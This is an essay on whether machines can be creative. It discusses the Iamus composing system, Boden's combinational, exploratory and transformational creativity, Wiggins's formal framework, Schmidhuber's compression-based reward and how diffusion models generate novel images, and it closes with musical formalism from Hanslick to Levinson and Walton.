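# What machine creativity requires: formal structure, intention, experience or value

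## What it means to call a machine creative

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have long argued about whether a computer program can be creative as a composer or a mathematician can. Programs have written music since late 1956, when Hiller and Isaacson programmed the *Illiac Suite* as an experiment on the formal side of composition, and later programs have produced paintings, poems, puns and strong moves in board games. Hardly anyone denies that some of these results are new or that people like some of them. The disagreement is about what else creativity requires. According to formal theories of creativity (also called "syntactic" or "computational"), it requires only the right operations on structures, such as combining them, searching among them or changing the rules that generate them, and a computer can in principle carry these out as well as a brain can. Opponents think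 creativity also requires an intention behind the work, an experience it comes from, or a value that its maker can recognise.

### A piece for orchestra

"Transits – Into an Abyss" is a dissonant modernist piece that the London Symphony Orchestra recorded for an album released in September 2012. Ball (2012), in *Introducing Iamus*, suggests it to people who like Bartók, Ligeti and Penderecki. Its composer, if a machine can be called one, is Iamus, a computer system that Francisco Vico's team built at the University of Málaga. All ten works on the album are by Iamus.

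Iamus composes by a computer version of natural selection. It starts with a population of very simple "genomes", each a compact set of instructions that the system unfolds into a score. The first genomes yield a handful of notes. Iamus mutates them, unfolds them again and evaluates each result with a fitness function, a formula that rates pieces higher if they meet certain requirements. The better pieces supply the genomes for the next round, and over many rounds the music grows longer and more elaborate. According to the survey *AI Methods in Algorithmic Composition* (2014), the researchers specify only the instruments and a preferred length for each piece.

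Ball writes that no human had intervened in preparing Iamus's music before the orchestra got the score. That is a fair description of a single composing run, but it can make Iamus sound more independent than it is, because the fitness function came from people. In *Melomics*, their account of the system, Sánchez Quintana, Moreno Arcas and colleagues report that they designed the function with professional musicians and coded nearly a thousand rules. For instance, a six-note piano chord for one hand counts against a piece because nobody could play it. Iamus also did not choose the name and dedication on the scores they reproduce.

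The musicians disagreed about the music. Lennox Mackenzie, the orchestra's chairman, told Ball that the expression marks seemed "arbitrary and meaningless" and that he doubted he would find anything if he delved into the music, though by the end he thought it "quite epic". Gustavo Díaz-Jerez, the pianist on the recordings, had collaborated with the Málaga team from the outset and so was not a neutral judge. He said he approaches these scores as he would an unsigned score found in a library, by analysing them to see how they work. Mackenzie seems to have been looking for someone who meant something by the notes, which Díaz-Jerez's approach does not require.

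### Product, process and creator

Someone who calls "Transits" creative could mean that the score is creative, that mutation and selection are a creative way of arriving at a score, or that Iamus is creative (though the credit may belong instead to the team in Málaga). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) begins from this distinction between product, process and creator.

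The product, the process and the creator can each be judged differently. Suppose a snowboarder's tracks happen to form an attractive pattern, visible only from high above. The pattern is new and good to look at, so the product meets the standard. So does the creator, since she can act on purpose and may even be a fine painter. But the process falls short because she never meant to make a pattern, and some philosophers deny on that ground that the pattern is creative. A product can also meet the standard when its creator does not. Several philosophers consider creativity in a person to be a disposition, a standing tendency to use an ability when the occasion arises, and one lucky sketch is poor evidence of that.

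Calling a product creative may also imply a judgment about the process that made it. Someone might admire an arrangement of stones on a beach, call it creative, and then learn that wind and waves put the stones there. They might still find it beautiful, but they would probably take back the word "creative". If that reaction is correct, the popular compromise that the music is creative but the machine is not works only if someone else, presumably the programmers, supplied a creative process.

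People also make the opposite inference, from an impressive product to a creative machine. Zanzarella (2024), in *The Problem of Musical Creativity and its Relevance*, points out that a random process inside a machine might produce a creative output, in which case the machine would be creative only by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "weak" artificial creativity, which means behaving as if creative by producing things that are valuable and new to the system, from "strong" artificial creativity, which means actually being creative. A fair number of programs arguably have the weak kind already, such as Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON, whose work has been in the Tate. Whether any machine has the strong kind depends on which requirements one accepts for the process and the creator.

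### New, valuable, surprising

Most psychologists who define creativity use what they call the standard definition, on which a creative product is new and valuable. The second term varies from author to author. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, use originality and effectiveness. The definition includes a second term because novelty alone is easy to achieve. A random string of letters may never have been written before and still be worthless, and Kant had already noted that there can be "original nonsense". Some philosophers nevertheless reject the value condition, often because of cases like ingenious torture. The definition concerns only the product, so a snowflake with an unusual and lovely shape appears to satisfy it. Philosophers who find that absurd look for a further condition.

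Much of the later writing on computers and creativity starts from Margaret Boden's work. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) defines creativity as a capacity for producing things, whether ideas or artefacts, that are "new, surprising, and valuable". Surprise interests her mainly as a clue to how an idea was produced. Different kinds of surprise go with combining familiar ideas, exploring a conceptual space (the elements and rules, such as those of tonal harmony, that determine which ideas are possible in a domain) and transforming that space. She also thinks it is better to ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, than whether it is creative.

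Her other contribution is to distinguish two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before. Newton and Leibniz, for example, worked out the calculus independently. Whoever came second was still creative, because the idea was new to him even though it was no longer new in history. H-creative ideas are a subset of P-creative ones, so P-creativity is the more basic notion and the one that matters to anybody asking how ideas come about.

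Boden also gives the everyday example of a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden considers the remark truly imaginative, unless the adults around the girl had been coaxing her towards metaphor and mentioning the key ideas in conversation. What she can take credit for depends partly on what she had been given, and this proviso is important for machines too.

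The meaning of "new to its maker" is not obvious when the maker is a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts an output as new in this sense if the program has not produced it before. That is a very weak standard, since a program could meet it by printing a stored Bach chorale for the first time. A stricter test would be whether the output was already present in the material the program works from, and applying that test requires knowing how the program acquired its abilities.

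### Programmed and trained systems

In a rule-based program, such as the one Kemal Ebcioglu wrote in the 1980s to harmonise chorales in the style of Bach, people write the instructions. Langland-Hassan explains in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence* that such a program has a fixed set of inputs, internal states and outputs, and that somebody must be able to state its rules, since otherwise nobody could have programmed it. A generative model is a neural network trained on existing works to produce new text, images or sound, without anyone writing its rules. The network consists of many layers of simple units, joined by connections whose strengths start at random values. A training procedure runs examples through the network, measures its errors and adjusts the strengths slightly to reduce them, repeating this thousands or millions of times. The result is a pattern spread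 over as many as billions of connections, which may not translate into any rule a person could state. FolkRNN, for example, is a network trained on a large collection of folk-music transcriptions that produces new folk tunes.

Langland-Hassan thinks the difference favours trained systems. If a machine merely follows a list of if-then procedures, he argues, then whoever wrote the list already had the interesting outputs in mind, and the novelty belongs to the writer. This seems too quick, because the makers of Iamus wrote nearly a thousand rules and cannot have had in mind the thousands of pieces it can produce. But Iamus doesn't fit neatly into the division. Its makers wrote rules for judging music and relied on mutation to find it, and the system never learned from examples. There is therefore little reason to suspect Iamus of recycling works from training data, as people suspect generative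 models of doing, and more reason to suspect that its programmers did the creative part.

### Meaning and purpose

Several of the objections to machine creativity use a technical vocabulary, and two of its words are dangerously alike.

Syntax is the arrangement of symbols and the rules that govern it, and semantics is what the symbols mean. Someone who knows no Hungarian could learn to put Hungarian words in an acceptable order by looking at their endings. She would then understand some of the syntax but none of the semantics.

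Philosophers use the term "intentionality" to mean aboutness. Zanzarella adopts the philosopher John Searle's definition of it as the property a mind has of being directed at objects and states of affairs in the world. The belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the weather. An intention is a purpose that guides an action, such as the plan to take an umbrella. Every intention has intentionality because it is about what the person means to do, but so do beliefs, fears and memories, which are not intentions.

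Zanzarella's argument shows how easy it is to confuse intention, in the sense of having a purpose, with intentionality, in the sense of being about something. He starts from musical formalism, the view that the content and value of music lie in its tonal structure and not in anything it represents. If music represents nothing, he reasons, composers cannot use it to express the content of their thoughts about the world. He concludes that musical creativity does not require intentionality, and that a machine that manipulates musical syntax could be creative in music just as people are. But even if formalism is right, it implies only that the piece need not be about anything. It does not follow that someone can compose without a purpose, or even without mental states that are about something. A plan to bring the opening theme back in the minor, for example, is about the theme.

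Zanzarella knows the difference between intentionality, or being about something, and intention. In a footnote, he treats a "deliberate act of will" as a separate and controversial requirement. Yet one of the works he cites for his claim about intentionality is a 1946 essay on intention by the critics Wimsatt and Beardsley, which concerns whether an author's plans should be the standard for judging a poem. Agreeing with them doesn't commit anyone to a view on whether music, or a composer's thought, is about something.

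It is just as tempting to make the opposite mistake and infer intention from intentionality. If researchers showed that certain states inside a generative model stand for keys and chords, that would be some reason to credit the model with intentionality, but not yet to think that it writes music on purpose.

### Experience and moral standing

"Experience" is also ambiguous. Phenomenal experience is what it feels like to be in a particular state, such as hearing a minor chord. Lived experience is the events of a creator's own life that a work may draw on, as when a composer writes a requiem after a death in the family. A newborn may well have phenomenal experience but has almost no lived experience. Someone who objects that a machine "has no experience" should say which kind it lacks, because the arguments differ.

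A moral patient is a being that can be wronged and whose interests count for their own sake. A moral agent is a being that can be responsible for what it does, and so can deserve praise or blame, like an adult who breaks a promise. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. "Moral subject" can mean either or both, so each time Zanzarella discusses treating musical systems as "moral and legal subjects", the issue could be how people may treat the machine, what the machine can be responsible for, or both.

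### Four candidate requirements

Boden lists the reasons people usually give for denying that a computer could be creative, however good its work. They say that the creativity is really the programmer's, that the machine is not conscious, and that it has no desires, preferences or values and so cannot judge what it is doing. They also say that a work of art expresses human experience or communicates between human beings, which rules machines out from the start. Boden does not argue these points there, because she is interested in whether computers can at least *appear* creative, but her list is a reasonable overview of the objections.

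Together with the formal theories, it suggests four things that creativity might require. The first is structure, meaning the right kind of operation on the elements and rules of a domain; formal theories hold that this is enough. The second is intention, on the view that nothing is creative unless an agent produced it by acting on purpose. The third is experience, phenomenal or lived. The fourth is value, which has a mild version (the product must be good in some way) and a stricter one (the maker must be able to tell that it is). Iamus operates on structures, and it satisfies the mild version of the value requirement if Díaz-Jerez is right about the music. It is much harder to argue that it meets the others.

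If a machine met whichever of these requirements are genuine, could people wrong it, or would it deserve credit for its music? Zanzarella holds that decisions about the moral and legal status of musical machines depend on the theory of creativity behind them. That may be true for some of the four proposed requirements and not for others. It is hard to see how a talent for rearranging chords could by itself give a machine interests that count morally, but a capacity for phenomenal experience might well do so, even if the machine never wrote any music.

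## Creativity as combination, search and compression

Formal theories hold that structure is enough for creativity, but not every operation on a structure can count as creative. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so a thorough shuffle almost certainly produces one that no pack has been in before, but people don't consider shuffling creative. A formal theory therefore has to specify which operations are creative without relying on intention or experience. If it relied on either, structure alone would not be enough.

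### Combining, exploring and transforming

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that were previously linked only indirectly, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds something new within a conceptual space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Boden's example of Dickens, who called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar had always allowed any number of adjectives before a noun, but few writers had used so many.

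Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Schoenberg made atonal music possible by dropping the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key. Lobachevsky and other mathematicians dropped Euclid's fifth axiom (roughly, that exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line), which led to non-Euclidean geometry. These results were impossible under the old rules, whereas Dickens's phrase was only unlikely. Boden thinks transformation can be the most surprising of the three types, but she doesn't look down on the others, and she says that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring.

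Boden saw that a computer can easily combine stored concepts forever, and that the difficulty is getting combinations worth having. JAPE, a 1990s program, makes punning riddles such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." It draws on a network of more than 30,000 units covering the sounds, spellings and meanings of words, but it still needs rules to determine which words suit each type of joke. Boden considered combination the hardest of the three types of creativity for computers, because no program then had anything like an adult's stock of knowledge and associations. Generative models trained on huge amounts of text have since weakened that reason, though they still have to produce more good combinations than bad ones.

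### Whether the hardware matters

Computer programs already capture the elements and rules of some conceptual spaces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boden uses this to argue that computers can be creative and that psychologists should explain human creativity in computational terms.

The first conclusion depends on functionalism, the view that a mental process is defined by what it takes in, how each state leads to the next and what comes out, whatever material carries it out. If creative thinking consists in combining ideas, exploring a conceptual space and transforming it, then a computer that goes through the same steps has the same kind of creativity as a person, just as a sum is the same whether a clerk or a calculator does it. The fact that the computer only follows a process doesn't count against this, because people must also produce their ideas by some process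 if, as Boden insists, creativity isn't magic.

This is a good argument against the view that neurons are special in themselves, but it doesn't show that structure is enough for creativity. A functionalist could believe that creative thinking involves pursuing goals, or caring how the work turns out, and that a machine would need these as further parts of its organisation. The hardware would still be irrelevant, but a program that only rearranged notes would lack those parts. Boden is more cautious, and says that whether computers could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer.

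### Wiggins's framework

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, set out to make Boden's account precise. He noticed that she does not separate the rules that define a style from the rules somebody uses to produce things in it. An expert organist and a beginner may both follow the rules of Bach's chorale harmony, but the organist has the technique to harmonise a tune at sight, while the beginner struggles.

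The framework has four main components. U is the universe of all possible items, finished or unfinished, including an empty one. R is a set of rules that scores every item in U from 0 to 1, and the items that score at least 0.5 make up the conceptual space, C. T is the set of rules a particular creator uses to move from item to item. Beginning with the empty item, T takes a list of items and produces the next list to work on. E is a set of rules for evaluating the results, and Wiggins leaves open what E should contain and where its authority comes from.

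Melodies of eight notes make a convenient small example. Ignore rhythm, stay within one octave, and let U contain every melody that uses the octave's twelve notes, along with the unfinished ones. The number of finished melodies in C then depends on R:

| Rules in R | Melodies in C |
|---|---|
| Seven-note scale, first and last notes fixed | 7⁶ = 117,649 |
| Seven-note scale only | 7⁸ = 5,764,801 |
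| Neither rule | 12⁸ = 429,981,696 |

A composer who starts with the strictest rules and removes the restrictions on the first and last notes makes the space of possible melodies 49 times as large. Also dropping the restriction to a scale multiplies that by about 75. The larger space contains all the old melodies and many that used to break the rules. This is a crude version of what Schoenberg did, since tonality involves much more than a choice of notes.

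T can be just as limiting as R. Suppose the two fixed notes are both C, at the bottom of the scale, and a composer's only technique is to move to the next note up or down. An eight-note melody has seven moves, and seven single steps can never lead back to the starting note, so she cannot write any of the 117,649 permitted melodies. If she also allows herself to repeat a note, she can write 127 of them. Wiggins calls this change of technique within the same style a T-transformation, whereas an R-transformation changes the style.

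The composer who moves only by step also shows what Wiggins means by "aberration", when a creator's technique leads outside the conceptual space. All her melodies end on D, F or A, so they break the rule about the last note. If some of them score highly under E, that is a reason to change R to admit them, but if none do, she should change her technique. A style can therefore change without anyone setting out to break a rule, because somebody's habits keep producing things it forbids. Wiggins later used the framework to describe the development of art music from the tenth to the twentieth century (*A Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems*, 2019).

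Boden generally considers transformation more significant than exploration. But changing R to admit one extra melody counts as transformation, though it may be trivial, while finding a melody in an enormous space that nobody else's technique could reach counts only as exploration, even if the melody is a masterpiece. Boden concedes that there is no clear-cut border, since any rule change, however small, permits something previously impossible. She would count a Sunday painter's slight departures from a style as exploration, so somebody has to judge which changes are fundamental. *The transformational creativity hypothesis*, an attempt to make her claim testable, concludes that "conceptual space" and "transformation" are still too vague for that, although this need not stop anyone from writing creative programs.

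### Can a fixed program change its own rules?

A program can transform its own conceptual space without changing its code if, as Wiggins proposes, it searches among the rules that define the space. For example, a program might have three switches that turn on or off its rules for the scale, the first note and the last note. It can try all eight combinations, generate some melodies with each, and keep a combination if it admits new melodies that E rates highly.

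Wiggins concludes that transformational creativity is exploratory creativity one level up. Boden replies that the two still differ, because exploring leaves the rules of a space alone and transforming changes some of them. Wiggins doesn't deny this. Boden also allows that the rules for changing rules may stay fixed, as they do in genetic algorithms, which, like Iamus, use mutation and selection.

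The program with three switches cannot invent a fourth rule, such as one about rhythm. Its programmer could give it a richer language for writing rules, but that language would have limits too. Some critics will say that the programmer did the transforming in advance, which is close to Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century objection that a machine originates nothing. If this ruled out transformation by machines, it would also rule out transformation by humans. A human brain presumably has some fixed ways of changing its habits, yet nobody infers that Schoenberg merely explored a space he was born with. It is more useful to compare how many rules each could have tried, and the program's eight settings are far fewer than the options open to Schoenberg.

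Wiggins also says a creator must be "in some sense aware" of its rules before it can transform them, and that a lucky change would only be serendipity. His reason is that a creator has to represent its own R and T to search for alternatives. A program can do that by storing its rules as data, so this kind of awareness doesn't require phenomenal experience.

### Reward for learning

Wiggins treats E as given. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) tries to derive a creator's preferences from learning. His creative agent has a model that compresses the full history of the agent's actions and observations, an algorithm that improves the model, and a separate learner that chooses the agent's actions. The agent receives a reward whenever the model improves, so the learner comes to choose actions that lead to improvements.

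A record is compressible if a shorter program can reproduce it exactly, as an instruction to play a figure eight times can replace a list of all its notes. In the simplest version of the theory,

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning.

Both figures are for the same history. Each includes the bits needed to describe the model itself, so the agent gains nothing by memorising everything.

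Suppose an agent hears sixty-four notes from a seven-note scale. Three bits are enough to specify a note, so the plain list takes 192 bits. If the passage consists of one eight-note figure played eight times, the agent can store the figure in 24 bits and the instruction to repeat it in, say, 16. With these invented numbers, and leaving aside the rest of the history, the rewards are:

| What the agent hears | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
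|---|---|---|---|
| A repeating figure with a pattern it can learn | 192 | 40 | 152 |
| Random notes | 192 | 192 | 0 |
| A repeating figure whose pattern it already knows | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Random notes earn no reward, however new they are, because they contain nothing to learn. The same is true of a shuffled pack of cards, so the theory needs no separate rule of taste to exclude it. The familiar figure is easy to compress, but it earns no reward either, because only improvement in compression counts. Schmidhuber describes an agent surrounded by red boxes, each containing a new and easily learned pattern, and blue boxes full of noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box. He thinks people choose melodies similarly. They tire of one they have just heard twenty times and get little from one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality. The reward depends on what the listener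 already knows, so the same melody can interest a beginner and bore an expert.

Schmidhuber's theory explains curiosity more convincingly than creativity. He treats Newton's law of gravity as a short program that compresses observations of apples and other falling objects. But a student who learns the law from a textbook may save as many bits as Newton did. Compression progress measures how much someone learns, so it does not distinguish the person who had the idea from a person who understood it. Schmidhuber could answer that his agent earns its reward through its own actions, as Newton did by investigating, but opening a textbook is also an action, and probably a more efficient way to learn the law.

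Schmidhuber writes that the main difference between his programs and human artists "may be only quantitative", a matter of better learning algorithms, longer experience and more computing power. The programs he was describing had spent only a few hours in very simple artificial worlds.

### New images from old patches

A generative model can produce new images without being rewarded for novelty. A diffusion model, for example, learns to remove random noise that its makers have added to existing images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and makes many small corrections. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) begins with the puzzle that these models produce new images even though a network that learned its task perfectly could only reproduce its training images.

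Leaving out some scaling factors, the perfect correction to a noisy image x is a sum of pulls towards the training images x₁, x₂ and so on:

correction = W₁(x₁ − x) + W₂(x₂ − x) + …

Each weight W is the probability that x is a noisy version of one particular training image. As x gets closer to a training image, that image's weight rises and pulls x closer still, until x is a copy of it. Any originality must therefore come from the network's failure to learn the task perfectly.

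Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two features of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The first is locality, which means that the correction to a pixel depends only on nearby pixels, so each patch of the image has its own set of weights and distant patches can drift towards different training images. The second is translation equivariance, which means that if the input shifts sideways, the corrections shift with it. The network therefore has no information about where a patch is, and the patch can drift towards a patch from anywhere in any training image. Equivariance without locality would yield only shifted copies of training images. Together, the two features produce a mosaic of small pieces of the training set, each of which fits its neighbours.

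Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner would generate only those two, but a local learner that looks at three-by-three-pixel squares can generate any image in which every pixel has the majority colour of the square around it. The number of such images grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. The formula needs no training, although they set the size of its patches by measuring trained networks. They tested it on handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and faces. The median r², roughly the share of the variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for, was about 0.9 or higher in each case and reached 0.96 for faces. The theory also predicts mistakes, such as trousers with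 three legs. In the late stages of generation, each correction depends on an area less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs there are already.

The theory applies to fairly small networks that use only convolution. Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which let distant parts of an image affect one another. For one such network, the theory's predictions matched the generated images with a median r² of 0.77 on a hundred images, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only memorises. The patchwork is evidently still part of the explanation, but attention often seems to form a coherent object from it, and Kamb and Ganguli do not yet have a full theory of how.

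Even in diffusion models without attention, locality can't fully explain how new images arise. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained convolutional networks with different numbers of pooling layers on the same thousand faces. Pooling layers shrink the image so that each output depends on a wider area. With four such layers, the network mostly copied its training images; with three, it generated new and fairly realistic faces; and with two, the faces were badly distorted. Another type of network, with no locality, copied the training set when its hidden layers had 1,000 units and generated new faces when they had 500 or 100.

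Other researchers have argued that locality comes from statistical properties of the data. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) suggests that data and architecture probably both contribute. Levine and Weiss likewise conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when the bias of its architecture suits the images it has to generate. The distorted faces are just as new as the good ones and come from the same sort of process, but they look less like faces, and people had to make that judgment. In Wiggins's terms, the network has a search strategy (T) but arguably no evaluation rules (E) of its own.

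### Defining creativity or modelling it

Wiggins defines a creative system as one capable of "achieving or simulating" behaviour that people would call creative in a human. Achieving and simulating can differ: a computer model of a storm produces no rain, although a computer model of addition does add. It isn't obvious which of these a formal model of creativity resembles. Covering both possibilities is sensible if the aim is to compare programs, but it leaves open whether a program is creative in the way a composer is. The definition also relies on a human standard without explaining it. People may call a composer's behaviour creative partly because they assume she meant to write what she wrote, in which case the definition implicitly includes intention.

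The functionalist argument requires the computer to go through the same steps as a person, not just to model them well. Whether it does depends on how finely one describes those steps. A collage artist and a diffusion model both make new things from old material, but only the model does so by pulling each patch of pixels towards a similar patch in the training set. Someone who paints a pair of trousers normally knows that there will be two legs before starting on either. For the networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied, any description detailed enough to explain the three-legged trousers is therefore also detailed enough to show a difference from human painters. Other programs might work differently, so this is not an objection to machines in general.

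### Does any reordering count?

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a critique of machine learning that draws on Heidegger, presents the patch mosaic as evidence that diffusion models merely mix and match. On this account, the network can line up a seam with a hem but fails to produce a coherent whole because it does not understand trousers as something for a two-legged body to wear.

The word "merely" needs some defence, because Kurt Schwitters made his collages by mixing and matching, and Boden counts them as historically creative. Formal theorists can also reject the shuffled cards without rejecting combination itself. Wiggins can require that E rate the result highly, and Schmidhuber can require that it contain something to learn. The black-and-white mosaics do poorly by Schmidhuber's standard, because someone who worked out the majority rule would save some bits on the first few images,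 but each later image would only repeat a known pattern.

Natural selection is a harder case for formal theories of creativity. Mutation moves through a universe of possible organisms, survival tests the results, and the process has produced eyes and wings. A formal theorist who counts Iamus as creative should probably say that natural selection is creative too, and some people readily accept this. Those who refuse because nothing was trying to make an eye are requiring intention as well as formal structure.

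The complaint about the trousers is different because it concerns understanding what a thing is for. It is reasonable for pictures of clothes but much weaker against a program that writes melodies. A melody isn't for anything in the way trousers are, and a composer may not have to understand anything outside the notes.

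## Music as pure form

A piano sonata doesn't depict physical objects, so a program can't spoil one by not knowing about them. Instrumental music is therefore the most promising case for a formal theory of creativity. Zanzarella bases his argument for machine composers on this case, and he says in a footnote that his conclusion holds only for music, not for other kinds of artificial creativity.

In the other arts, he thinks creativity requires intentionality. A machine might arrange words into a fine poem by chance, but a truly creative poet's work presents the content of her mental states. Zanzarella (2020), a seminar paper with the same title as the later article, adds that on this view the truly creative subject behind a machine's poem would be the programmer. He makes an exception for music on formalist grounds. The word "horse" refers to horses and a painted horse looks like one, but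 a chord has no fixed reference to anything in the world. If music represents nothing, composing takes only skill with musical syntax, which sufficiently powerful computers can also have.

He also claims that the only thing to understand in music is what each element does within its system, for example how a dominant chord leads back to the home key. If so, Searle's objection that a computer handles symbols without understanding their meaning does not apply to music.

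The argument has a gap that has little to do with music. Zanzarella brought in intentionality to rule out accidents. If music doesn't need it, then either a random process that happens to produce a good fugue is creative, or something else has to exclude it. He leaves it to listeners to call the results creative, but they would hear the same fugue however it was produced. A formal theorist could fill the gap by looking at how the process works, since a search that tests and improves its results is not an accident. But that claim about the process would not follow from the premise that music represents nothing.

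### Hanslick and the composer's mind

Zanzarella takes that premise from Eduard Hanslick, the Viennese critic whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eduard Hanslick (1825–1904)* describes as the commonly acknowledged founder of musical formalism. In *Vom Musikalisch-Schönen* ("On the Musically Beautiful", 1854), Hanslick attacked the view that the subject of music is feeling. He argued that hope involves the thought of a happier state to come, and that without this thought only a vague inner motion remains. Music cannot state thoughts, so it cannot represent hope. It can reproduce only the way feelings move, their speed and how they swell and fade. Several feelings may share the same movement, and a single feeling such as love can be gentle or stormy.

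He supported this with examples from famous vocal music. In Gluck's opera about Orpheus, an aria that moved audiences to tears begins "I have lost my Eurydice". A contemporary of Gluck's pointed out that the melody would suit "I have found my Eurydice" at least as well. Handel took the music for "For unto us a child is born", in *Messiah*, from an Italian duet that complains about blind love and cruel beauty.

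Hanslick held that musical beauty "consists wholly of sounds artistically combined". He compared music to a kaleidoscope, which delights people with changing forms that depict nothing. But he considered music the direct product of a creative mind, and the optical kaleidoscope only "a cleverly constructed mechanical toy", so a composing program that produces such forms might still not fit his account of music. He described composing as "a mental working on material", in which the composer unites sounds by acts of free imagination, not by "mechanically stringing them together". He thought the forms of music were full of *Geist*, a German word for mind or intellect. Some scholars doubt that he was a formalist, partly because he refused to separate form from content.

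Zanzarella therefore relies on a writer who would probably have rejected his conclusion. Zanzarella could reply that Hanslick's method makes the composer's mind irrelevant. Hanslick says that whatever is not clearly contained in the music is, for practical purposes, nonexistent. In his view, a theme is thrilling because of its extreme intervals, not the composer's extreme grief. If the composer's grief is irrelevant to what the music is, perhaps the composer's intellect is too. In 1854 Hanslick had little reason to wonder whether anything but a composer could produce the same forms.

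The reply works for the product, but Hanslick also says that a piece should bear the stamp of intellect and that the music itself must provide the evidence for it. If a machine's score provides the same evidence, then either the machine has an intellect or the evidence can mislead people about where the score came from. A formalist can accept the second possibility and still enjoy the score. That possibility is less helpful to Zanzarella, who wants to say something about the machine, because it means nobody can tell from the form of a piece what sort of process made it.

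### Ideas about notes

Zanzarella concedes in another footnote that composers express musical ideas, which are about forms, figures and tones. He denies only that they express non-musical ideas, which are about things in the world beyond the notes. This concession is bigger than it looks, because a decision to delay a cadence (the point where a phrase comes to rest) or a plan to bring a theme back in the minor is about something, and listeners can hear the result. Composers' intentionality therefore does contribute something to the music.

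A composer's purposes can also matter to a listener who cares only about form. The philosopher Kendall Walton remarks that a listener might not think to listen for a recurring series of intervals until he learns that the composer meant to structure the work around it. The intervals were in the score all along, so a formalist can say that the listener has learned to hear what was already there. Still, the purpose he learned about concerned only the work's form.

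None of this proves that composing requires such thoughts. A program might arrive at the same delayed cadence without them, but the reason would have to come from how the program works. Musical formalism can't provide that reason, because it is compatible with a composer who thinks very hard, but only about notes.

### Sad music without a sad composer

Other critics deny that form is meaningless. In 1980 the philosophers Peter Kivy and Stephen Davies independently proposed what became known as enhanced formalism. They argued that the movement of music can resemble the way people behave when they feel an emotion. A slow, sinking line, for example, resembles the way a sad person walks or talks. They took the sadness to be an objective property of the music. Hanslick was reluctant to go that far, though he thought Gluck deserved some blame for the Orpheus aria, since music has accents that express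 deep sorrow more truly.

Jerrold Levinson, by contrast, thinks a passage expresses sadness if suitably experienced listeners readily hear it as an expression of sadness by someone they imagine in the music. This imagined person need not be the composer.

If any of them is right, Zanzarella is wrong to treat emotional meaning as something that listeners only add from outside. But this does little to weaken his conclusion. Kivy compares sad music to the face of a St Bernard, which looks sad whatever the dog feels. A program could likewise produce a sinking line without feeling anything, and Levinson's imagined person can be just as sad in a machine's adagio as in Brahms's. A defender of machine composers may do better with Kivy than with Hanslick, because she can admit that their music is moving without attributing sorrow to the machine.

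Songs are a more serious limit on the argument. Hanslick set aside music with words, titles or a literary programme because he thought that only instrumental music could show what music does by itself. But Zanzarella's examples include Vocaloid, Yamaha's singing synthesiser, whose songs have lyrics, and lyrics are about things. Even "Transits – Into an Abyss" has a title. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Music*, most analytic philosophers of music have primarily discussed Western classical works, so the theory behind the argument may also be biased towards those works and may not hold for a lullaby or a national anthem.

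### The same notes in a different year

Levinson is better known for asking whether musical works are simply structures of sound. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *the ontology of music* gives two reasons for thinking they are not.

If a musical work were only a structure of sounds, nobody could create one, because the structure would already exist as a possible arrangement within the musical system. Every eight-note melody, for example, exists as a possibility before anyone writes it down. Levinson thinks composers do create their works, so he identifies a work with a structure of sounds and instruments *as indicated by* a particular composer at a particular time. *Jerrolda Levinsona ontologia dzieł muzycznych*, a Polish study of his theory, objects that this fits badly with his treating works as types, the general patterns of which performances are instances, because types are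 usually thought not to begin to exist.

A formal theorist can probably accept that composers discover their works. Non-Euclidean geometry presumably existed before Lobachevsky discovered it, and people still call him creative.

The other, more troublesome reason is that two works with identical notes can differ in how witty, brash or original they are, because they come from different contexts. Levinson's most relevant example is Mendelssohn's overture to *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, which was highly original in 1826. An overture with the same notes, written independently in 1900, would have been very unoriginal. The structure is the same in both cases, so originality must depend on something besides structure.

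Walton extends the point to properties that seem to be in the sound itself. *Aesthetic Properties* (2020) restates two claims he had combined in his 1970 paper "Categories of Art". The first is that people perceive aesthetic properties, such as serenity, in a work. The second is that examining the work alone, however thoroughly, will not reveal which ones it has, because people always perceive a work in some category. In a classical sonata, the sequence of exposition, development and recapitulation is standard, meaning that it helps to make the piece a sonata, whereas the themes vary from one sonata to the next. Listeners tend to take the standard features for granted and notice the variable ones.

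Walton's most famous example is visual. Imagine a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* whose surfaces rise and fall in different ways. To people there, Picasso's canvas would be a perfectly flat guernica. They might well find it cold or lifeless, though most visitors to the museum find it violent. Walton holds that these people would be wrong about the painting, because a guernica is the wrong category to see it in. Whether a category is correct depends partly on the work's origin, including what its maker intended and which categories the maker's society recognised.

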